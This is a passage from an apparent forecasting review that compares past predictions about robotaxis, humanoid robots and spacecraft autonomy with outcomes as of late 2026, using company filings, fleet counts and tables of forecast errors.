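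The same filings contain a measure of remote help that the companies declined to give Senator Markey. Waymo's remote staff gave help to stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, or about once every 200 miles. This is far less often than the "every few miles" that Brooks reported as a common belief, although the count may leave out advice given to moving cars. The rate is still about five times the limit of one request per 1,000 miles that a strict definition of "driverless" might set.

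Outside California, the evidence comes more from Waymo's own statements, and the totals depend on how people count. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, says the service operated in 13 metropolitan areas as of 1 September, but lists 14 and notes that San José would make 15. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, also counts 14. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, gave the total as 15 in October.

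Of at least 3,800 cars in all, San Francisco had more than 1,200 and Los Angeles more than 900, while San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa had dozens each. Adding a city can therefore add very little service. Existing areas are also growing. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes additions in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within one week in October.

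Waymo's target is a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. According to FutureSearch, a company that researches forecasting questions, Waymo reported 250,000 a week in April 2025, more than 400,000 in early February 2026 and 500,000 in late March. It then stopped updating the number, and on 17 November a spokesperson still said "over half a million".

In the autumn, Waymo was somewhere between half and two-thirds of the way to its target, with little time left. It gave 357,000 rides a week in California in September. The state had about 55% of Waymo's cars, so if cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total was about 650,000 a week. Cars in cities Waymo entered recently are probably less busy, which would lower the total. Herger's estimate of about 4 million rides a month, which would put Waymo close to its target, looks too high. It assumes 1.4 million monthly rides in the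 San Francisco Bay Area alone and scales up by the area's share of the fleet, but the regulator's figures show an average of only about 1.3 million a month for all of California in July and August.

Waymo plans equally steep growth for its fleet. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported in October that Waymo had 4,000 vehicles and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, paid for partly from $5 billion of new debt. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, adds an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would require Waymo to double its fleet in ten weeks. The previous doubling, from roughly 1,800 cars in August 2025, took about a year.

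### Other operators

Tesla is the second-largest robotaxi operator in the United States by registered vehicles. In November 2026 it was running cars without a supervisor in Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, while its San Francisco Bay Area service still had a safety driver in every car. Tesla passed Waymo on the Texas register on 10 November, by 1,302 vehicles to 1,297. Registration authorises a car to operate without a driver but doesn't mean it is carrying passengers. By October, Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 3.3 million unsupervised miles in total, about a tenth of the distance Waymo drove in California in a single quarter.

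Amazon's Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026. Its vehicles have never had a steering wheel. At the start of the year, Brooks judged Zoox to be about two years behind Waymo.

Cruise's history shows the risk of assuming that today's leader will keep growing. It was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city, San Francisco, and it later expanded to others. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had just hit, and Cruise was not fully open about what had happened. Its owner, General Motors, suspended the service later that year and closed it in December 2024. A forecast that extended Cruise's growth from the summer of 2023 would have been badly wrong within months, although the number of driverless taxi rides in the country kept rising because Waymo took its place.

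In China, Baidu's Apollo Go reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, roughly what Waymo had reported that April. Its competitor Pony.ai had over 1,000 robotaxis at the end of 2025 and aimed to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. These are company figures and already a year old, so they are better as a starting point than as a current count.

Driverless trucks are at a much earlier stage. In 2021 Aurora, an American developer, planned to launch a driverless freight service in late 2023. It moved the date to the end of 2024 and then to April 2025, when its first driverless trucks began hauling goods between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer. Aurora was about a year and a half late in demonstrating driverless paid freight, and later still in running a service with an empty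 cab.

### Crash rates

A bad safety record could stop any of these services, as it stopped Cruise, so forecasters need to estimate how safely the cars drive. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, even though its cars drove more miles. Hubbard puts the rate at 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published data in this form. Collisions per ride also fell by about 29%, so the additional empty driving doesn't explain the improvement.

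These figures cannot show whether Waymo is safer than a human driver. The regulator counts any contact, however minor, while most figures for human drivers come from police reports. The news site Electrek put the human rate at about one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or 2 per million. Waymo's rate of 6.0 is three times that, but the human figure leaves out minor crashes that drivers didn't report to the police.

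Waymo's own researchers published a more careful comparison in 2025. They compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in four cities with police-reported human crashes in the same places, adjusting for which streets the cars drove on and for unreported injuries. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims, which don't depend on whether police file a report. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers would be expected to have.

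Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large, but both studies have limits. Waymo took part in each of them. The Swiss Re study found only two claims for bodily injury, so the exact percentage is uncertain. Most of the driving was on city streets, so the results are weak evidence about freeways, where crashes are deadlier. Some of the reduction in injuries per mile may also come from the missing driver rather than from better driving, because a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, while nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were in empty cars. Liability claims mostly avoid this problem because they come from other people.

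Tesla has published much less safety data than Waymo. In January 2026, Electrek estimated from federal crash reports that Tesla's robotaxis had crashed about once every 55,000 miles. Human drivers crash about once every 200,000 miles, including unreported crashes. Tesla's fleet was small and most of its cars still had safety monitors aboard, so the estimate is a poor guide to how its unsupervised cars perform now, but it is a reason not to assume that they are as safe as Waymo's.

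Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure because they are rare. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper that Schneier cites in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive to show that it was safer than human drivers. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had the same death rate r, the chance of seeing no deaths in n miles would be e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when n is about 3/r, or 250 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive that far without a death before its record was good evidence that it was safer. If deaths do occur, or if the cars are only slightly safer, the distance needed can be billions of miles.

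The paper concluded that existing fleets would take tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive far enough. That was reasonable for the test fleets of 2016, and its main argument still holds, since no company can drive that far before it launches a service. But a calculation based on current fleet size can quickly go out of date if the fleet grows. At its recent pace, Waymo would drive 250 million miles in California in less than two years.

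### Forecasts that were too cautious

Brooks was right that executives in 2017 were too optimistic, but his own dates were too cautious. In January 2018 he predicted that no city would have a robotaxi service with arbitrary stops before 2032. If Waymo's San Francisco service counts, one arrived in about 2024, eight years before his earliest date. An executive who in 2017 had promised such a service for 2020 would have been wrong by four years, half of Brooks's error.

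In January 2026 Brooks wrote of Tesla that cars with no steering wheel were "years away from any realistic deployment" and that he wouldn't be surprised if they never came. Tesla began selling rides in the Cybercab in Austin that September and in Dallas in November. By 4 December it had registered 1,224 of them in Texas. Brooks could argue that this is not yet "realistic deployment", since riders have complained of long waits and wrong drop-off points, and federal regulators are examining Tesla's claim that the car meets safety standards. But members of the public were paying for rides eight months after he made the prediction, so it is hard to call it correct.

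Tesla's history probably misled Brooks. Musk had missed nearly every date for a decade, which was good reason to doubt the next date and the numbers, but only those. Brooks went further and wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service". In the same month, the company began removing the safety monitors from some of its cars.

Other sceptical predictions have held up. In 2018 Brooks said that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In January 2026 he noted that, to prove him wrong, Waymo would have to reach ten cities that year, as it had promised, and then five times as many in 2027. It has reached 14 or 15, so it would still have to more than triple that number in 2027. He also expected no public freeway to have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and there is still no sign of one.

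### How often Waymo kept its own dates

Waymo promised to open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did, although passengers there book through Uber and may get a human driver instead. Brooks listed five more cities that Waymo promised for 2026: Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. Herger's list for 1 September shows working fleets in all five, four months before the deadline, so Waymo kept all seven of these promises. It had also opened in Nashville, Denver, San Diego and Tampa.

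The list makes Waymo's record look a little better than it is. In March 2025 the company also announced that it would carry passengers in Washington, DC, in 2026, but the city was not among those open in September. Waymo needed a change in the law there, which it could not make itself. Its announcements have been most reliable for places where driverless service was already legal and its own preparations were the main obstacle.

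Waymo's good record on near-term dates does not extend to Tesla. Musk named six cities that would get driverless Tesla rides in 2025, and none had them on time. In January 2026 Tesla planned to open in seven more cities by the end of June. It had opened in two by then, and it opened in three more in July. A forecaster judging a planned launch in a new city should start with the company's own record and then check whether the law already allows the service.

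Waymo has been much less accurate in predicting the size of its business four years ahead than in predicting which cities it will open in the next year. In March 2018, it and Jaguar announced that up to 20,000 electric cars would join Waymo's fleet in the first two years of production, which could provide a million trips a day. Waymo now hopes to have 20,000 cars of all kinds by the end of 2027, and it gives somewhat more than half a million rides a week.

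The table gives the main forecasts and targets, with outcomes as of early December 2026. "Open" means that the deadline has not passed.

| Forecast or target | Date due | Outcome | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2000: one-third of ground combat vehicles unmanned | 2015 | Missed; the Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009 | 11 years and growing |
| Bezos, 2013: Amazon drone delivery in four or five years | 2017–2018 | First US customers in December 2022 | 4–5 years late |
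| Musk, 2015: complete autonomy in about two years | End of 2017 | First paid rides without a monitor in January 2026, in limited areas | At least 8 years late |
| Executives around 2017: 18 predictions in Brooks's table | By 2025 | None met by January 2026 | Up to 7 years and growing |
| Brooks, 2018: city robotaxi with arbitrary stops | No earlier than 2032 | Similar service in San Francisco in 2024, with remote helpers | 8 years too cautious |
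| Brooks, 2018: robotaxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo in 14 or 15 areas | Open; likely to be correct |
| Waymo and Jaguar, 2018: up to 20,000 cars | About 2022 | About 4,000 cars of all kinds in October 2026 | At least 4 years late |
| Musk, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis | End of 2020 | None in 2020; 1,958 registered in Texas in December 2026 | 6 years and growing |
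| Aurora, 2021: driverless freight service | Late 2023 | Began in spring 2025; observer soon returned to the cab | About 1½ years late |
| Musk, January 2025: unsupervised paid service in Austin | June 2025 | Opened with monitors; some cars without them from January 2026 | 7 months late |
| Musk, 2025: Tesla service in six more cities | End of 2025 | Three had driverless rides by July 2026 | 4–6 months late for three; 11 months and growing for the rest |
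| Waymo: Austin and Atlanta | 2025 | Both opened | None |
| Waymo: five more cities | End of 2026 | All open by 1 September | None |
| Waymo: a million paid rides a week | End of 2026 | "Over half a million" in November | Open; likely to miss by a third or more |
| Brooks, January 2026: Cybercab "years away" | 2028 or later, if "years" means at least two | Paid rides from September 2026 | At least 15 months too cautious |

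## Robots: what was predicted and what is at work

Forecasters have usually expected useful robots too early, especially in homes, but banks and research firms have recently underestimated how many humanoid robots would ship. Both mistakes are possible because most of the humanoids that ship don't do the work forecasters had expected robots to do.

### Robots in the home

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that reliable household robots for cleaning and other chores would be everywhere by 2019. This was mostly wrong. Robot vacuum cleaners were a common product by then, but most homes had none, and no robot on sale could tidy a room.

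That was typical of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Stuart Armstrong, who studies AI forecasts, split them into 105 statements and got 34 volunteers to mark them. About half of the marks were "false", about 15% were "weakly false", and about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true". An earlier exercise on Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 came out roughly even between true and false. He made both sets in 1999, so the ten-year predictions did much better than the twenty-year ones. The result is a poor base rate for robots, because some of the worst marks went to predictions about virtual reality.

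A forecaster who thinks Kurzweil's 1999 predictions were wrong only about the dates could correct them in two ways. He predicted that household robots would be everywhere in 2019. Adding ten years changes that date to 2029, and doubling the time he allowed changes it to 2039. His predictions for 2009 can't show which correction is better, because both change the date to 2019.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was more careful about timing. In *A Robot in Every Home*, Gates (2007) compared robotics with the computer industry of the mid-1970s and wrote that nobody could say with certainty when, or even if, robotics would take off. He set no date himself but quoted those of others. South Korea's information ministry hoped to have a robot in every home by 2013, a target the country missed by a wide margin. The Japanese Robot Association predicted that personal robots would be a $50 billion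 industry by 2025, up from about $5 billion.

The industry had to grow only about 13% a year to meet the Japanese forecast, but it almost certainly fell well short unless the count includes drones or cars. IDC put the 2024 world market for robot vacuums, by far the most common home robots, at about 20 million machines and $9 billion.

Gates was more accurate about what the robots would look like. He expected most of them to be specialised machines that looked nothing like the humanoids of science fiction. A drawing in his article shows a home with robots that vacuum, mow the lawn, fold laundry, keep watch, and hand out food and medicine. Robot vacuums and mowers have since become ordinary purchases, but laundry-folding robots have not. The two that succeeded travel over a surface and don't have to grasp objects.

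Humanoids for the home are only beginning to appear. Some are the small, toy-like models that IDC started counting in 2026. The company 1X, by contrast, opened orders in October 2025 for Neo, a $20,000 robot meant for housework, and planned to have a remote operator guide it through chores it hadn't learned. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that every humanoid company's current plan for customers' homes involved teleoperation. Sales of such robots are therefore weak evidence that a machine can do housework, since buyers may be paying largely for a person to clean remotely.

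Brooks also mentions a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030, which would be about 13 million robots. IDC, whose forecasts have been rising, expects a little over 750,000 to ship worldwide that year. If shipments grew steadily from about 60,000 in 2026 to that level, the total over the five years would be about 1.5 million, across all countries and uses.

### Brooks's dates for hands, homes and elder care

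In January 2018, Brooks predicted when robots would gain several abilities they would need in the home. He expected dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and hoped they would be by 2040. A robot that could navigate almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, would appear in a laboratory no earlier than 2026, as an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and as an affordable one no earlier than 2035. A robot that could help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and using the toilet, would come no earlier than 2028.

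None of these predictions has failed, since "no earlier than" sets only a lower limit. But in January 2026 Brooks judged that he had been too optimistic, because he had expected more progress by then. The clearest case is a robot that carries a parcel the last ten yards from a van to inside the front door. He had predicted a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2025 and deployment no earlier than 2028. He had seen no demonstration, and now doubts that anyone will deploy such a robot this decade.

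His evidence for the other abilities is similar. Suction grippers have become much better at picking items out of jumbled piles, but jointed hands have improved very slowly. Amazon's Astro and a vacuum cleaner from the company Matic navigate homes impressively but can't go up or down a single step. A few laboratories have shown robots that help elderly people with one task, but no laboratory has shown a robot that can help with many.

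Brooks made these predictions on the same day as his robotaxi predictions, where his earliest date was about eight years too late. He was too cautious about cars and, by his own account, not cautious enough about robots. Moving all his dates earlier to correct for pessimism would have improved his robotaxi predictions but made his robot predictions worse. A likely reason for the difference is that a car does its job by avoiding contact with things, while a robot that lifts a patient or carries a parcel has to make contact and control the force.

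Brooks's description of current humanoids deserves more doubt. In January 2026 he wrote that their makers had not demonstrated the robots doing any practical work and that the robots could not recharge themselves. By then Figure's robots had loaded parts at BMW for months, and the Chinese company UBTech had shown its Walker S2 changing its own battery. Brooks also thought the excitement about humanoids was "starting to crack at the edges", citing company leaders who called their own products overhyped. In the next six months, IDC counted more than five times as many humanoids shipped worldwide as in the same period a year earlier.

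Brooks has built humanoids since 1992 and knows the engineering well, but his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for some jobs. His record is a good reason to expect slow progress on robot hands, though it is much weaker evidence of how many robots people will buy.

### Tesla's Optimus

Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, is a useful case because Elon Musk has made so many dated predictions about it. Tesla announced the robot in August 2021 as a machine for dangerous, repetitive and boring jobs. When Tesla showed prototypes in September 2022, one walked on stage and waved, while a sleeker version could not yet stand unaided.

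On an earnings call in January 2025, Musk said Tesla's internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 Optimus robots that year. He said it would "probably not" succeed, but he expected several thousand and was confident that they would be doing useful things by the end of the year (Electrek, 2025). Fortune (2025) also reported both figures. Later accounts often give only the larger one, which makes the miss look worse than it was. But Electrek (2026) found that Tesla never came close to building even thousands in 2025, and Musk said in January 2026 that Optimus was still in research and development and that Tesla's factories were not using it "in a material way".

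Tesla had even higher hopes for 2026. The main message of its January 2025 call, according to Steiner (2025) in *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus*, was that things would "go ballistic next year". By January 2026 Musk was warning that early production would be "agonizingly slow", according to Fortune (2026). In April he declined to give a production target for the year and said the robots would begin with simple factory skills, Electrek reported.

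Production then started. *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises a September report by the news site The Information, which said Tesla had gone from a few dozen robots in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, and aimed to pass 1,000 a week by the end of the year. If "several hundred" means 300 to 700, and the rate held from mid-August, Tesla would build about 6,000 to 14,000 robots by the end of December. Musk's forecast of several thousand would then have come true a year late.

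His forecast that the robots would do useful things has not come true. According to The Information, Tesla was keeping most of them for internal testing and data collection, and they could do only simple, repetitive tasks. Even with hundreds of thousands of hours of training data, they could take days to learn a basic task.

Tesla's own figures don't show how many Optimus robots it has built. In its third-quarter report, the company announced that production had begun in Fremont, California, and that the first robots had met its standard for mass production. But 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, notes that the report gave no figures for Optimus output, orders or revenue.

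On the October call, Musk named the hands, the robot's durability and its AI as three obstacles. Lambert (2026) explains in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that the fingers have to be soft enough to hold delicate objects but tough enough to survive constant wear, and that they can't heal as human skin does. The robot's custom gears are also not yet reliable. Tesla is developing a touch-sensing glove that workers can replace quickly, instead of relying on sensors built into the hand. Musk also said Tesla had to make sure that a robot would not wear out after a month.

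The AI problem is partly a shortage of data. Tesla's customers generate data by driving their cars, but there is no comparable fleet of robots. Tesla therefore plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. At 500 robots a week, building these alone would take 20 to 40 weeks. A question such as "Will Tesla build 20,000 humanoid robots by the end of 2027?" could therefore resolve yes even if none of the robots worked for a paying customer.

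| Date of statement | What Musk or Tesla said | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Musk hoped to have production ready by 2023 | About three years late |
| June 2024 | One to two thousand robots at work in Tesla's factories in 2025 | Missed; no material use by January 2026 |
| July 2024 | "Hopefully" high production for other companies in 2026 | Missed; Tesla now expects first outside deliveries around the end of 2027 |
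| January 2025 | Several thousand built in 2025 (the plan was 10,000) | Missed; Tesla probably reached this number in 2026 |
| January 2025 | Those robots doing useful things by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2026 | No significant production until about the end of 2026 | About right, or slightly too cautious |
| April 2026 | Production to start in late July or August | About right |
| October 2026 | A video of unscripted tasks within a month or two | Open until about 21 December |
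| October 2026 | 20,000 robots a week in a year at the earliest | Open |
| December 2026 | Large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 | Open |

Musk's 2026 forecasts about the start of production were much more accurate than his earlier ones, probably because Tesla was already installing the line. The same was true of the Cybercab. EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) reports his latest date for large-scale production. Meeting that date depends on solving the problems with the robot's hands and AI as well as on running a factory.

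One way to adjust the date for outside deliveries is to measure how fast it has slipped. In July 2024 Musk hoped to supply other companies in 2026. In October 2026, 27 months later, he put the first deliveries at around the end of 2027, 14 months away. If "in 2026" meant by that December, the date slipped 12 months in 27, or 0.44 months for each month that passed. If it keeps slipping at that rate, the wait from October 2026 is:

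14 ÷ (1 − 0.44) = 25 months

That puts the start of deliveries in late 2028. If "in 2026" meant mid-2026, the date slipped 18 months over a 27-month period, so the wait becomes 42 months and deliveries begin in spring 2030.

This rough calculation uses a single pair of dates, and it may understate the slippage, because Musk originally hoped for high production and now promises only first deliveries. But Tesla has a working production line, which it lacked in 2024, and it could meet the date by delivering a few robots to one friendly customer. A forecaster could reasonably put the middle estimate for regular deliveries in late 2028 and still leave a fair chance of a token delivery on time. Large sales in 2027 are very unlikely, since Musk said not to expect them.

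### Forecasts that were too low

While Tesla was missing its dates, other companies shipped more humanoids than analysts expected. Morgan Stanley first forecast shipments of 14,000 in China for 2026, and by IDC's count the market passed that within six months. Liao (2026) reported in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* that the bank had raised its forecast twice by the start of July, to 50,000.

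The last revision deserves less credit than an equally accurate January forecast, because half the year was already over. Scoring a bank only on its final number for each year makes its forecasts look much better than they were when investors needed them. A fairer record would include both the January and July figures, with the date of each.

In spring 2025 Bank of America expected about 18,000 humanoids to ship worldwide that year. Unlike the bank forecasts that were too low, this one almost exactly matched IDC's count, though it exceeded Omdia's. It was also more than twice the IFR's count of humanoids sold for industrial and professional use, so a client who took it as a forecast of working machines would have expected far too many.

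In early 2024, Goldman Sachs made a longer-range forecast of more than 250,000 humanoid shipments in 2030, almost all for industrial use. IDC now forecasts three times as many for that year. Goldman has been wrong so far about industrial use, since factories and warehouses take fewer than one in five humanoids.

That mistake about buyers may explain much of the error in the numbers. A forecast based on how many factory jobs a humanoid can do, and how quickly it repays its cost, will give a small number for 2026 because the robots are slow and unreliable. It leaves out universities, rental firms, shops that want to draw a crowd, and families who buy a robot as a toy. These buyers don't need a robot that can replace a worker, and prices have fallen enough for them to afford one. Unitree announced a humanoid at $5,900 in July 2025, less than many laboratories pay for a robot arm.

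Demand from shopping centres and laboratories can also stop growing sooner than demand from factories. A dancing robot draws a smaller crowd once every shopping centre has had one, and a laboratory needs a limited number of machines, but a factory that found a robot cheaper than a worker would have reason to buy hundreds. The recent forecasts were too low because analysts missed a market for robots that do little work, so their errors are not a reason to expect robot workers sooner.

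### What the shipped robots do

Counterpoint Research counted only about 4,000 humanoids shipped to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026. The number that went straight to regular work could be lower, because a factory may buy a humanoid to try it out.

The best-known factory trial is Figure's at BMW in Spartanburg. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours, loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. They worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays. Each cycle of three parts took 84 seconds, including 37 for loading. Over all the running time, the robots averaged about 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds.

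These figures come from the company, but they are specific enough to be useful. They cover one task, in which parts arrive in a known place and go into a fixed holder. Figure found that the forearm failed most often, because it packs motors, wiring and cooling into a small space. Tesla has similarly found that the hand and its machinery are the hardest hardware to make last.

Agility Robotics has a longer-running commercial site, a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, where its two-legged robot Digit moves plastic boxes for the logistics company GXO. In November 2025 Agility said that Digit had moved more than 100,000 boxes there since mid-2024, an average of fewer than 300 per working day. This meets the definition of deployment, because Digit does real work for a paying customer, but the scale is small. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, was among the company leaders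 who tried to lower expectations in late 2025. He said the industry was still working out how to make "a humanoid robot that does useful work". Executives gain little by playing down their own products, so such remarks deserve more weight than their promises.

Brooks's former company Rethink Robotics sold thousands of Baxter and Sawyer robots to factories between 2012 and 2018. They had one or two arms on a fixed or wheeled base and no legs. One Sawyer in an Oregon factory had logged 35,236 hours, or nearly 17 years of 40-hour weeks, when it shut down in late 2025. That is about 28 times the total running time that Figure reported at BMW.

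It is much harder to tell how much of the work humanoids do by themselves, because makers rarely publish the share of time that a person is in control. Videos and public demonstrations are a poor guide. In January 2024 Musk posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt, and viewers spotted a gloved hand at the edge of the picture making the same movements. At a Tesla event that October, Optimus robots mingled with guests, mostly under remote control. Some of Tesla's competitors now label their videos as involving no teleoperation. For a working site, a forecaster would want to know the hours of remote control per hour of operation, how often a worker had to step in, and whether either figure is falling.

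Safety rules limit where the robots can work. Industrial robots have an emergency stop that cuts power to the motors. A two-legged robot needs its motors to balance, so cutting the power could make it fall on someone. Rethink had a simpler version of this problem with arms that might drop onto a worker. It solved this with a circuit that made each unpowered motor act as a brake, but that would not keep a walking robot upright.

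Makers can reduce the danger by building smaller, lighter robots, which is one reason so many of those on sale are the size of a child. But a light robot can't carry heavy parts or support an elderly person, two of the jobs that forecasters cite most often. Light models are the easiest to sell in large numbers, so growth in their sales is weak evidence of when robots will do those jobs.

### Ordinary robots

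Few of the robots at work are humanoids. Factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, bringing the number in operation to about 4.66 million, according to the IFR. If humanoid shipments to factories and warehouses continued at the rate Counterpoint found for early 2026, they would reach about 8,000 in a year. That is 1.5% of the number of industrial robots installed in 2024 and less than 0.2% of the number in operation.

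Amazon said in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. Many of these are low, wheeled units that slide under a shelf and carry it to a worker, so the worker doesn't have to walk to it. Amazon's fleet alone is about 40 times the number of humanoids that IDC counted worldwide in the first half of 2026.

These machines succeeded because their buyers changed the workplace to suit them. A welding arm stands behind a fence and receives each car body in the same position, and a shelf-carrying robot has a floor to itself. The argument for humanoids is that they could work in places nobody has redesigned. But a humanoid has to be better value than a person, a conveyor belt, a fixed arm or a robot on wheels, and those other machines will keep improving. Forecasters should therefore give "robots will do most of the lifting in large warehouses by 2035" a much higher probability than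 the same statement about humanoids.

The difference in numbers also affects the choice of reference class. Industrial robots took more than sixty years to reach 4.66 million after the first one was installed at a General Motors plant in 1961. Humanoids may spread faster because they can use existing parts and factories, but the industry's early history also includes failures. Rethink closed in 2018 because it could not sell enough robots, although it had thousands in factories and laboratories, some of which ran for years.

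## Space: what was predicted and what has flown

Forecasts about AI in space need separate track records for onboard autonomy, in which a spacecraft makes its own decisions, and for orbital data centres. Space agencies have relied on onboard autonomy for more than twenty years, while orbital data centres have so far flown only as small test machines.

### How a Mars rover finds its way

NASA's Perseverance rover has been driving on Mars since 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California send it a destination and mark areas that it must avoid. Its navigation software, AutoNav, then repeats these steps:

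1. Two cameras photograph the ground ahead, and the software compares the pictures to work out how far away each point is.
2. From those distances it builds a map of the ground's height, up to about 15 metres ahead.
3. It generates many possible paths towards the destination and ranks them.
4. It checks the best-ranked paths for safety. For each wheel, it estimates the highest and lowest positions the wheel could take, then works out the worst possible tilt and whether a rock could touch the rover's belly. It rejects any path that might fail.
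5. The rover starts along the best safe path while the cameras and software prepare the next stretch.
6. The software compares successive pictures to measure how far the rover has really moved, because wheels slip in sand. If the rover slips too much, or no path is safe, it stops and waits for instructions.

In 2023, Verma and colleagues reported in *Science Robotics* that AutoNav, Perseverance's autonomous navigation system, had evaluated 88% of the 17.7 km the rover drove in its first Martian year, or about 15.6 km. In December 2025, NASA put the share above 90%. The older rover Opportunity used its own autonomous navigation for only 2.4 km in 14 years, about 5% of its total distance. Much of the improvement came from a second computer that processes images while Perseverance is moving, whereas earlier rovers had to stop to process them.

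The 88% is a share of distance and doesn't measure how many of the decisions AutoNav made. On open ground AutoNav may only confirm the route an engineer would have chosen, and people still decide where the rover goes and why. A forecasting question about "autonomous driving on Mars" should therefore specify the measure, just as one about robotaxis should specify how remote help counts.

A forecast should also say whether the AI runs onboard or on Earth. In December 2025, JPL used Anthropic's AI model Claude to plan two Perseverance drives, of 210 and 246 metres. Claude worked on Earth from images, and engineers checked its commands before sending them, so this was AI planning but not onboard autonomy.

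### Satellites that sort pictures and avoid collisions

An imaging satellite can take more pictures than it has radio time to send, and clouds spoil many of them. The European Space Agency (ESA) launched Φ-sat-1 in September 2020 with a small neural network that discarded pictures more than about 70% covered by cloud. The network's designers reported 92% accuracy, with about 1% false positives (usable pictures the network would have discarded). The chip ran on 1.8 watts, so this kind of autonomy can need very little computing.

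From 2003, software on NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite searched new images for events such as volcanic eruptions and rescheduled the satellite to take more. The software began as an experiment, but NASA adopted it for routine operations until the satellite retired in 2017. In a 2025 JPL test, a satellite looked ahead along its orbit, detected clouds and selected within 90 seconds where to point its camera.

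Automatic collision avoidance is in use on a much larger scale. SpaceX sends its Starlink internet satellites tracking data on nearby objects, and software on each satellite decides whether to move. SpaceX told US regulators that the satellites made 144,404 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2024 and May 2025, or roughly 20 each, up from 49,384 in the same months a year earlier. But SpaceX moves a satellite at a much lower collision risk than most operators do, about 3 in 10 million compared with a common standard of 1 in 10,000, and it has lowered its threshold over time. Projecting the manoeuvre count forward would therefore mix growth in traffic with changes in SpaceX's threshold.

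### How the agencies' plans turned out

Space agencies' roadmaps give dates for missions that need autonomy, and those dates have often been wrong. The agencies seldom forecast what share of the work a machine will do by itself.

ESA's Aurora programme, drawn up in the early 2000s, planned to launch a rover called ExoMars to Mars in 2009 that would navigate between targets on its own. ESA now plans to launch it in 2028, 19 years late. ESA struggled to pay for the mission, the parachutes failed in tests, and after the invasion of Ukraine ESA ended its partnership with Russia, which was to launch the rover. These problems, rather than the navigation software, were the main causes of the delay.

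In the late 1990s, NASA planned to launch missions in 2003 and 2005 that would bring Martian rocks back to Earth by 2008. One craft would have had to find and catch a canister in orbit around Mars without live help from Earth. NASA abandoned that schedule after losing two Mars spacecraft in 1999. In January 2026, Congress declined to keep funding the latest plan to return samples.

NASA also overestimated how far Perseverance would drive. Before launch, it expected the rover to average about 200 metres per Martian day, but the 17.7 km it covered in its first Martian year works out at 26 metres a day. The gap is smaller if NASA meant only days when the rover drove. Perseverance covered 347.7 metres on its best day that year, but it spent most days studying rocks. The 200-metre figure was therefore about right as a forecast of how far the rover could drive in a day, but several times too high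 as a forecast of its average.

Some plans were too cautious. Perseverance carried a small helicopter, Ingenuity, which had to fly itself because of the radio delay. NASA planned up to five test flights in 2021, but Ingenuity made 72 before a hard landing damaged its rotors in January 2024. Five flights was the length of the test programme, not NASA's estimate of how long the helicopter would last, but a forecaster who used it as an estimate would have underestimated the number of flights by a factor of 14.

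A method can succeed in a test long before space agencies use it routinely. In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent plan and carry out the Deep Space 1 probe's activities for about two days. The program met its test objectives despite a software fault. More than twenty years passed before a NASA Mars rover began scheduling its own activities with an onboard planner, because managers of expensive spacecraft that couldn't be repaired had little reason to take the risk. Onboard autonomy is therefore likely to spread first in missions that cannot work without it, and slowly elsewhere.

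### The computers that have reached orbit

Ordinary computers have worked in orbit for years. Hewlett Packard Enterprise sent a commercial server to the International Space Station in 2017, and it ran there for well over a year. The recent launches differ because they carry chips for running or training large AI models.

| Craft | Launched | Chips | Power or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Three-Body constellation, first 12 satellites | May 2025 | AI processors on each satellite | 5,000 trillion operations per second in all |
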